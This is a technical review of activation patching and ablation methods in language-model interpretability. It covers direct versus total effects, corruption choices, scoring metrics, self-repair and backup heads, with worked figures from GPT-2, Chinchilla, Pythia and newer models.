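In the example, the first term is +1.66 and the second is −2, so they sum to −0.34. The first term can be nonzero even for a component that writes nothing in the read-out direction. If a component contributes only the 1 in the second coordinate, removing it leaves the output at 1.34 if the scale is frozen, but raises the output to 1.41 if the scale is recomputed.

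A single head changes the scale of a large vector much less than this, but its effect on the answer is also small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared direct logit attribution, which treats the normalisation as linear, with the measured direct effect for every attention head of a GPT-2 model. On average, the two measures differed by 49% of the typical effect size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the two measures were identical.

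A frozen scale is better for deciding which layers produced the answer, because each component's score then reflects only its own output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) freezes the scale for that reason. A recomputed scale is right for predicting the model's output after the edit.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding Gaussian noise to the key words, as Meng and colleagues did, and replacing those words with similar ones.

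One comparison tested two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding noise and replacing words, on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. It restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the end of the subject's name. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, but with replaced words the peak hardly stood out. Across different numbers of MLPs restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the more concentrated effects.

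Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the Mary and John sentences suggest why word replacement and noise give different results. Some late heads in GPT-2 small copy the answer from earlier in the sentence, and on clean prompts 58% of their attention goes to the right name. After a word replacement, they copy the other name instead. After noise, their attention is split, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that steer these copying heads brought back the full logit difference after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean run) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted the copying heads in a way that restoring their usual inputs could not repair.

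Noise and replacement can also measure different things. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that GPT-2 small continues prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-" with a number 88.1% of the time. Feeding noised input to head 5.6 lowered this rate to 82.5%, and doing the same to head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. When the heads instead received input from a prompt with a different number, the rates were 88.0% and 88.3%. The researchers suspect that these heads detect whether the word is a number at all. A study of how the model uses the number's value should exclude these heads, and of the two methods only replacement does so.

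Even with word replacement, the result depends on which word is replaced. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three main copying heads when they changed the second "John", but nearly every variant of the method found all three when they changed the first mentions of the two names.

Unintended differences between prompts also affect the result. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how Qwen3.6-27B represents the language of a passage. Some prompts asked for the symbol that a small table assigned to that language, and control prompts asked an unrelated question. The measured difference between the two kinds of prompt was 26% larger when only the first kind contained the table, and so the name of the language, than when both contained the table.

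### What each direction of patching can establish

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer makes "Prize" more likely if both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising identifies both embeddings, the head, and the neuron, since corrupting any of them breaks the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted, while the neuron's clean value already includes the effects of everything before it.

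The layer where a denoising profile peaks may not be the layer that performed the computation. Neither denoising nor noising shows that the researcher has found the smallest set of components that can perform the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring a model with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences isolate what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend corrupting everything outside it with prompts that vary every property the circuit is supposed to use.

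### Choosing the score

A probability cannot fall below zero, which makes it a poor score for finding components that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name in the Mary and John sentences. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads, 11.10, had an effect of −0.022, so the probability score missed it, but the logit difference detected it. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the right name's probability was only 0.0005, and the probability score missed both heads.

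The choice of score also affects which positions look important. For the factual prompts with replaced words, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when measured in logit difference.

The logit difference can make damage look like recovery. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that logit and increase the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust this measure most, but they advise checking the two logits separately. They advise against using accuracy for exploration because it attributes the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the answer over the threshold.

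More recent work still prefers logits. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count letters in words, uses them because they give a more stable recovery score than probabilities. It is less clear whether a measurement inside the model can replace one at the output. *Weight Patching* (2026) scored each component of Llama-3.1-8B both ways, by the similarity of an internal vector to a reference and by the shift in the whole output distribution. The two methods produced nearly identical maps of important components on one task.

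Mazaheri used a variant of the logit lens to measure how strongly the model represented a language at a given layer. Patching the residual stream at layer 39, that layer's attention output, or a single head changed this reading by amounts within 12% of each other, but their effects on the answer's score differed by a factor of 7.4. The difference in the reading between prompts that needed the language and control prompts peaked at layer 26 when expressed as a percentile rank in the vocabulary, but at layer 41 on a logarithmic scale of ranks. The percentile barely distinguishes first place from twenty-fifth among 248,320 tokens, so it understates differences between the layers where the representation is strongest. The answer's score is therefore a safer basis than the lens reading for claims about the answer.

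### Patching several layers at once

Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together to get a clearer signal. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. In the original setup, which corrupts the input with noise and measures the effect in probability, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the peak from the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

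Part of the excess could arise because probability is nonlinear in the logits, but with other scores too, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a joint patch stops corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers together perform a step that none performs alone. Direct effects of components on the logit difference cannot show such an excess when the normalization scale is fixed, because they add up exactly. A peak from patching a window of layers can't be assigned to any one layer, so Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first.

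### States that no real input produces

A patch can put the model into a state it would never reach on its own, and the resulting effect may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one form of this problem, for patches that replace only a vector's component along one direction.

A vector with two coordinates can reproduce the problem. The first coordinate is +1 for one prompt and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is 0 for every real prompt, so neither coordinate carries the difference between the prompts to the output. Replacing the component of (−1, 0) along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which raises the output from 0 to 1. Replacing the entire vector would give (1, 0) and leave the output at 0. The partial patch has activated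 a pathway that the model doesn't use for this information.

Exchanging whole vectors avoids this problem, since each vector comes from a real run. But if the other positions or components keep their old values, the combination may still not match any real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods often produce states outside the model's natural distribution.

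The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tries to detect such cases. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags patched activations whose Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread in each direction, is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the difference between the original outputs, and pernicious otherwise. Without further scaling, an ordinary draw from a Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions has a distance of about 32, so researchers should set the distance threshold using held-out clean activations. A large effect from an unusual state may also be genuine, so researchers should treat the pernicious label as a reason to investigate.

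### Errors in the code

Researchers usually patch a model with a hook, a function that is called when a given layer runs and can overwrite its activations. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) describes what happened when the hooks and the saved states did not match. Marín appended either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to the same question, then copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time. A score of 1 meant that the correct token's logit fully recovered. LLaMA-2 13B averaged about 0. StableLM-2 1.6B averaged about 1 at every depth, and 1.38 on the control questions.

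Marín traced the StableLM-2 result to how the model's code stores its layers. The saved states were misaligned with the layers that received them, so the patch inserted nearly finished states at every layer. Marín excluded the model, reasoning that a valid patch cannot recover the answer at the first layer or score above 1.

Neither rule holds in general. A single component can score above 1 if others work against it. In the two-layer model of the previous section, layer 1 had a direct effect of −2 while the gap between the prompts was only −1.6, which gives a score of 1.25. In Marín's design, a correct patch should give full recovery at every layer. The two inputs differ only in their last token, so all earlier positions hold identical vectors. Replacing the state at the last position therefore turns the rest of the incorrect run into the correct run, and the score must be exactly 1 for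 every question, or exactly 0 if the patch covered only earlier positions. StableLM-2 fails this test, but LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, whose results Marín kept, also fail it, with standard deviations close to 1. Their apparent lack of an important layer may therefore also come from an error.

Testing cases with a known answer catches most mistakes of this kind. Patching a run with its own activations must change nothing. Replacing the residual stream at all positions must reproduce the other run's output, whichever layer is patched. Replacing it only at positions before the first token that differs between the prompts must have no effect. If the prompts end in the same token, the direct effects of all components must add up to the gap between the two runs, measured at the same scale.

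### How certain is the peak?

Nearly every layer profile has a peak, but the peak may move with a different sample of prompts. Mazaheri tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt contained a table such as "Swedish → V, Turkish → Z", a passage, and a request for the symbol that matched the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at the last few tokens with the stream from a donor prompt, whose passage was in another language. If the patch transfers the language, the model should answer with the symbol that the original prompt's table gives for the donor's language. The score is how often the model gives that answer minus the average rate of the other wrong answers, so a patch that only makes the model guess at random should score about zero.

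Mazaheri then assigned the donors to the 150 prompts in three different ways. Before patching, the model answered 92% of these prompts correctly.

| Patched layer | Pairing A | Pairing B | Pairing C | Accuracy after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.067 | 81% |
| 39 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 55% |
| 42 | 0.367 | 0.320 | 0.377 | 53% |
| 45 | 0.227 | 0.330 | 0.337 | 45% |

Layers 39 and 42 tie for the largest effect under pairing A, while layer 45 has the largest under B and layer 39 under C. Mazaheri concludes that none of the pairings justifies naming a peak layer. The band from layer 39 to 45 is stable across pairings, as is the absence of an effect at layers 24 to 33. From layer 48 on, the effect remains positive but accuracy falls to about 20%. Patching at these later layers probably copies much of the donor's finished computation, which is a reason to report accuracy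 alongside the effect.

The number of patched tokens mattered at least as much. Replacing only the final token raised the rate of the predicted answer by 0.025, which is within the noise, while replacing twelve tokens raised it by 0.338.

Results for single heads were the least stable. In a second task, where the model had to track objects as they changed places, Mazaheri tested 42 components under four pairings. The pairings produced 21, 19, 15 and 23 statistically significant components, but only 14 were significant under all four. Ten of the twelve components that Mazaheri lists as unstable were individual heads with very small effects. Results for whole attention layers and the residual stream were stable across pairings.

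Choosing the best layer and measuring its effect on the same prompts also tends to overstate the effect. Mazaheri chose layer 39 using at most 25 examples. Layer 39 scored 0.400 on those examples and 0.364 on 55 others, so its score fell only slightly on examples that weren't used to choose it.

### A checklist for reporting a layer profile

1. State what the patch replaces (a component's output or the whole residual stream), at which positions, and what stays frozen, including MLPs and the normalisation scale.
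2. Say which run supplies the activations and which receives them.
3. Show an example pair, list everything that differs between its prompts, and give the number of pairs and the reasons for excluding any.
4. Report the logit difference, both answers' logits and the accuracy of the patched run, for every layer tested.
5. Patch single layers before windows, and give the window size with any joint result.
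6. Report the results of the tests with known answers, for each model separately.
7. Compare patched states with ordinary activations that played no part in fitting the comparison.
8. Repeat the sweep with other pairings and give the range for each layer. If the highest layer changes, report a band.
9. Choose layers on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another.

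## Component exchange on paired prompts: which layers write the answer directly

When researchers exchange components between matched prompts, the layers with the largest total effects often don't write the answer directly. Poonia and Jain measured total and direct effects for the personas that a prompt can assign to a model. They used questions from MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

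Poonia and Jain used 16 personas in four groups: racial or national (Asian, Indian, African, British), colour (White, Black, Brown, Yellow), positive (good, intelligent, bright, sharp) and negative (bad, dull, stupid, dumb). The neutral prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." They ran most of the experiments on Llama 3.2 1B and repeated the layer-by-layer patching on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

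The personas changed the answers only slightly. On average, the negative ones gave the correct option a probability 0.0027 lower than the positive ones did, and the racial and colour personas showed no clear pattern. For patching, Poonia and Jain therefore formed ten pairs of personas and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under the first persona and incorrectly under the second. In Llama 1B, this left from 71 questions per pair (good and sharp student) to 300 (helpful assistant and White student). They then put activations from the first persona's run into the second persona's run.

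With $\Delta$ for the change that a patch causes, their score is

$$\Delta_r = \Delta\,\text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o\,\in\,\{A,B,C,D\}} \Delta\,\text{logit}(o)$$

A patch that leaves the correct option unchanged but lowers each of the other three by 1 scores 0.75, so components that help by suppressing wrong options also get positive scores.

In Llama 1B, which has 16 layers, patching at all token positions gave consistently high total effects for the MLPs of layers 1–3 and the attention of layers 9–11 across the ten pairs. Llama 3B gave similar results. Qwen had additional peaks at its 18th MLP and first attention layer. Of the MLPs, only those near the end of the network had any direct effect, so the early MLPs acted entirely through later components. Poonia and Jain don't report direct effects for attention layers, so it remains unclear how much the middle attention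 layers contribute to the answer directly.

The early MLPs have no direct effect, which is not very surprising, since attention must first bring information about the persona to the last position.

Poonia and Jain selected questions that the model answered correctly with the neutral prompt and incorrectly with a persona. Patching in activations from the neutral run considerably improved the answers of the Asian and White personas, and they infer that the patched components introduce bias when a specific identity is present. But this selection made the neutral activations likely to help. Llama 1B answered 262 questions correctly only as a helpful assistant and 227 only as an Asian student, a net difference of 0.25% of the test. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the persona affects the computation than of how much it harms the answers.

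### From the persona token to the answer

To trace how the effect reaches the answer, Poonia and Jain patched the MLPs only at the persona token. For the first MLP, this had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. Since the persona token comes long before the answer, a later attention layer must carry the effect forward.

The effect of patching the persona token fell quickly after the first layer. But the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 still had large effects when patched at all positions, so those effects must come mostly from other tokens. This suggests that attention starts to spread the persona information very early.

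Attention patterns support the link to the middle layers. Patching single heads in Llama 1B identified eight with large positive effects and four with large negative ones, all in layers 9–15. Five of the twelve consistently attended more to the persona token when it named a racial identity. When Poonia and Jain replaced the first MLP's output with its output under a positive or negative persona, heads that had focused on the persona token attended to it significantly less, even when the replacement was limited to that token. The first MLP therefore affects where the middle heads attend. Path patching from that MLP to those heads, with other routes frozen, would measure how much of its effect on the answer passes through them.

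Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs process meaning as well as syntax. The first layer's result has a simpler explanation. An MLP's output there at the changed token depends mostly on that token, so exchanging the output is close to exchanging the word. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports very high scores at the first layer for both attention and MLP outputs when patched at all positions, and attributes them to the different words in the two prompts, not to reasoning about time in that layer. The persona result likewise shows that later layers use what the first MLP writes about the word "bad", but not that this MLP computes how a bad student would answer.

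Subtracting the direct from the total effect, as Poonia and Jain do, gives the exact indirect effect only if the read-out is linear, which a recomputed normalisation scale prevents. Let $x$ be the final residual vector of the unpatched run, $\delta$ the change in the patched component's output at the last position, and $\eta$ the sum of the later components' responses. Let $d$ be the read-out direction, and $s_D$ and $s_T$ the scales in the direct-effect and total-effect runs. Then

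$$\text{total} - \text{direct} = \frac{\eta\cdot d}{s_T} + (x+\delta)\cdot d\left(\frac{1}{s_T}-\frac{1}{s_D}\right)$$

The first term is the contribution of the later components. The second is a by-product of normalisation and vanishes only if the two scales are equal or $(x+\delta)\cdot d$ is zero. If the score after the direct exchange is 2 and the later responses raise the scale by 1%, the by-product is about −0.02, which is negligible compared with an effect of 0.5 but not with one of 0.03.

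### Components that write and components that prepare

An earlier paper, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found the same division in GPT-2 small. It used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The corrupted prompt replaced the start year's last two digits with 01. The score was the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones.

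The researchers patched only the direct path from each component to the output and found that the main direct contributors were one attention head and the MLPs in GPT-2's last four layers (8–11). They then read the MLPs' outputs with the logit lens. MLPs 9 and 10 raised the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raised those of roughly the first 50 years after it. MLP 8 showed no such pattern, so the researchers suspected that it worked mainly through the later MLPs. They tested this by patching its direct and indirect paths separately, and did the same for the other MLPs.

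| MLP | Fall in performance, direct path patched | Fall in performance, indirect paths patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 can act only directly. These percentages cannot be added up, because the score is a difference of probabilities.

The lens is even less informative about the attention heads that supply these MLPs. The token they raised most was the start year, which is a wrong answer. They mainly bring the start year to the last position, where the MLPs use it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes this as a general error: when a component acts indirectly, projecting its output onto the vocabulary shows a side effect and gives an illusory interpretation. If an MLP acts through a later head, one should multiply the MLP's output by that head's $W_{OV}$ matrix before projecting it. This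 multiplication doesn't help with components that act by changing where a later head attends.

Measuring total effects on the same kind of task can select layers at the opposite end of the network. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) exchanged whole MLP outputs at all positions on greater-than prompts. In its conventional comparison model, it selected the MLP of layer 1. Exchanging that MLP's output moved the logit difference 95% of the way to the other prompt's value. As in the persona study, a patch this early covers the changed token and may do little more than swap the word.

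Wang and colleagues traced a chain of such steps for the sentence about Mary and John. They replaced each head's direct contribution with its value on a sentence with three random names. Replacing the contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) greatly reduced the logit difference. These "name movers" are the copying heads in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed each name's early representation through the heads' output matrices. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

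Four heads in layers 7 and 8 determine which name gets copied. They attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first one. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with those from a sentence in which the names had swapped roles, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A search for direct effects on the output finds the name movers but misses these four heads, because they affect the output through the name movers.

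### The same division in larger models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on Chinchilla 70B, an 80-layer Google DeepMind model. They studied how it gives the letter of the right option on MMLU questions, a task on which the 7-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. On 128 prompts, they calculated each component's direct contribution to the right letter, relative to the average of the four letters. Of the 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 at once from a prompt with a different right letter recovered most of the model's accuracy.

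For individual components, total effects matched direct effects only loosely. One head in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. It attends from the last position to the end of the correct option's text. Path patching showed that its output strongly affects where a set of later heads attend, and those heads copy the correct option's letter into the answer. They include the head with the largest direct effect, which is in layer 40.

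The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. They suggested that later layers may tone down overconfident logits, or that mixing activations from two prompts causes side effects. They considered dropping components with low total effects from their list, but these effects varied too much between prompts. When the right answer was B, almost all 45 components had negative total effects.

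More recent models also concentrate the direct writing in late layers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how Qwen and SmolLM3 models infer labels from examples in the prompt. Flipping the classes changed the answer's margin by −1.33, and attention in the last six layers (30–35) contributed −1.12 of that. "Reader" heads, which collect the labels for these late heads to copy, contributed only −0.36 directly, while the late MLPs contributed +0.25, in the opposite direction. Half of the direct change came from 14 heads in Qwen and 8 in SmolLM3, while reaching 80% took 46 and 45 heads. As in Chinchilla, a few heads have large direct effects and many others have small ones.

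Components that prepare the answer can also be in late layers, so depth alone doesn't distinguish them from components that write it directly. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used path patching on prompts that teach Gemma-2 9B to add one to every sum, so that 1+1 is 3. In this model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 41, the final "consolidation" heads were in layers 40 and 41. The heads that feed into them, which infer the extra step from the examples, ranged from layer 25 to layer 39.

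Total effects can also be largest in late layers. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patched every attention head and MLP between requests that call for different software tools. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, the summed effects rose with depth. Attention accounted for 80–88% of the total, but only because heads far outnumber MLPs. The average MLP had 1.9 times the effect of the average head in Gemma and 4.2 times in Qwen.

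A component labelled a "writer" has not necessarily been shown to affect the answer directly. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied prompts with misleading hints, such as a user who suggests a wrong option. They restored the outputs of eight heads at the last position to their values without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting errors in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. They call some of these heads "writers". A head qualifies if patching it reverses many errors and it usually attends most to something other than the hinted letter. These criteria use total effects and attention patterns, not direct effects. They tested the path from "readers" to writers only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effects of three random heads.

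### What a ranking by direct effect gets wrong

Direct measures have an advantage when a task involves several steps. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for the heads that resolve conflicts between examples in a prompt. Patching clean activations into a head that detects a conflict removes the conflict before later heads can resolve it, so the detecting head scores highly even though it resolves nothing. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because it measures what each head writes when it receives the conflicting evidence.

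Ranking components by direct effect leaves out those that only prepare the answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that it also overstates the importance of late layers, which project more directly onto the output. In that paper, the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from each half changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half.

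### Components that push against the answer

When Wang and colleagues searched for direct effects, they also found the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's score, 10.7 and 11.10. Like the name movers, these "negative name mover" heads attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. In a copying test with the sign of their output reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

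Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads make the model less confident in its predictions, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 90% of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer) is 0.47. If it makes the same choices with a probability of 0.90, the loss falls to 0.33. A component that lowers the score of the model's top answer can therefore improve its predictions overall while having a negative direct effect on every prompt the model gets right. This explanation is still a guess for heads 10.7 and 11.10. GPT-2 small ranks the right name higher in 99.3% of these sentences, so any benefit would have to come mainly from other text.

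The late MLPs in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* may have a similar role. They favour the most frequent label in the prompt, which opposes the change when the classes flip but could be a reasonable default when the examples are unclear. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a case where suppression does lower task performance. In Gemma-2-2B, a subset of heads found by path patching outperformed the full model, which suggests that some of the excluded heads suppress the right answer.

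Lowering a token's score helps when that token is the wrong answer. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found a negative mover head, 19.1, that attends only to the repeated name ("John" in the example). By lowering that name's score, it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. The head is called negative because it lowers the score of the token it attends to, but the sign of its direct effect depends on which token that is.

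Merullo and colleagues also tested this head on questions about the colours of objects in a list, where the head normally does little and the model is right 49.6% of the time. When they forced the head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. Doing the same with three heads that steer the name movers raised it to 81.5%, and combining the two changes raised it to 93.7% without any new mistakes. The intervention relied on knowing which colours were wrong, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model. But it shows that a head that only lowers scores can correct many errors when it attends to the right places. Removing such a head because of a negative score on one task could remove an ability that the model needs on another. Removal may also change what the remaining heads write, since backup heads took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers.

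## Ablation experiments: when direct and total effects disagree

The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that ablation can understate what a component does. McGrath and colleagues measured this error across an entire 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a set of factual statements with the ending left off, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

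They measured the direct and total effects of every attention layer and every MLP at the last token of each prompt. The replacement outputs came from other prompts. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged over 15. The score was the logit of the intact model's top token minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

In most layers, and on most prompts, the total loss from ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This is unexpected, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution to the answer and may also remove information that later layers use. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers.

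### Where the missing loss goes

McGrath and colleagues traced the gap to particular layers by comparing direct effects before and after each ablation:

1. Run the intact model and record each layer's direct effect on the top token.
2. Ablate one layer, let the rest of the model run, and record the direct effects again.
3. Subtract the first set from the second. Layers before the ablated one don't change, and the ablated layer's own effect drops to about zero. Any change in a later layer is a response to the ablation.

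When they ablated the attention of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention of layer 20 raised the answer's score much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs, which lower the leading token's score in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation.

To see how regular the response was across prompts, they plotted each prompt's summed changes in later layers against the direct effect of the ablated layer and fitted a line. The slope gives the share of the loss that later layers restore. It was about 70% at middle layers and stayed below 100% at every layer past the 13th, so these ablations still did some damage on average. The prompts followed the line most closely at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance.

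Changes in attention mattered more when earlier layers were ablated, but when layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLPs. The most predictable compensation was therefore weaker suppression of the answer rather than another attention layer taking over.

Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as expected if they prepare information for later layers. The last layers' effects were almost entirely direct, because few layers come after them to respond. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a similar division in transformers that classify rows of tables, where later layers partly make up for a skipped middle or late layer but not for a skipped early one.

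The comparison depends on how effects are scored. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the raw drop in the target's logit and the change in its margin gave opposite directions for an ablation's effect in up to 45% of cases for GPT-2, 40% for OLMo-2 1B and 17% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Subtracting the average logit, as McGrath and colleagues did, removes shifts that all tokens share but not those that only the plausible answers share.

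### Single heads and the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. Their models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, all from 2023 or earlier. They measured self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect, so their measure includes the responses of both the final normalisation and later components.

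On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied a lot. For the same head, self-repair could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's entire contribution on another, where ablating the head therefore improved the prediction. Some heads had sizeable direct effects that showed no clear relation to the loss from ablation.

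Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from later components. Pythia-1B runs the attention and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation follows the heads of the last layer, yet the total effect of ablating some of these heads is still smaller than their direct effect. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, and the normalisation then scales up what is left. For one head in Pythia-160M, ablation shortened the vector on 91% of the tokens where the head contributed most when the replacement output came from other text, and on all of them when the replacement was zero. If the right token's logit is 15, scaling it up by 2% adds 0.3, which offsets more than half of the loss from removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5.

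Rushing and Nanda suggest that the normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. However, the calculation they describe divides by the head's direct effect, not by the amount of self-repair, and it counts negative shares as zero and shares above 100% as 100%. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

Later studies attributed smaller shares of the repair to the normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and the remaining heads and MLPs for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the normalisation. The difference from earlier results may be partly due to the score they used, which was the right name's lead over the wrong one. That lead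 was about 4.6 logits, so enlarging it by 2% adds only 0.09.

Rushing and Nanda also found repair in individual neurons of the last MLP. The neuron that compensated most on a given token had usually been lowering the correct token's score before the ablation, and lowered it less afterward. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 often made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensated varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

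### How much a model restores

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models (2023), which were all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed name-retrieving heads until the direct contribution had fallen by roughly 0.8 logits. They then measured how far the correct name's lead fell, first letting all later components change and then holding the main responding heads at their outputs from the intact run.

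| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in lead, free to respond | Fall in lead, responding heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that supported the right name slightly increased its lead. When the heads that respond to the removal were held fixed, the lead shrank instead, so the increase came from their response. At 2.8B, the loss is twice the contribution removed, probably because the heads held fixed also affect what later layers write.

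Larger models restored less, partly because they had less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, the heads that suppress the retrieved name reduced its lead by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final value. In the 12B model, they reduced it by 0.2 logits, or 5%. The responses in the large models still matter, since the loss at 12B nearly doubles without them.

The 6.9B model restored about a third of the lost contribution, less than half of what McGrath and colleagues measured in a Chinchilla model of nearly the same size. They ablated whole layers on factual prompts, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference is a good reason not to correct an ablation result using a repair rate from another model or task.

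### Backup or weaker suppression

A later component can compensate by starting to write the answer or by suppressing it less. Both happen in GPT-2 small when researchers ablate its name movers. The backup heads attend more to the names and copy them, while the two negative heads attend less and so suppress less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to the negative heads.

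The backup heads can make up for almost the entire loss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers, and the right name's lead of 2.57 changed by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven separate ablations.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether they could find the backups without knowing in advance which heads they were. They ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance. This ranking scored 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. In the intact model, a backup that writes nothing is indistinguishable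 from a head with no role in the task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such a head's response is already operating before any ablation, rather than switching on after a failure. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value on the true version of a statement to the value on the false version, instead of deleting the neurons, and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

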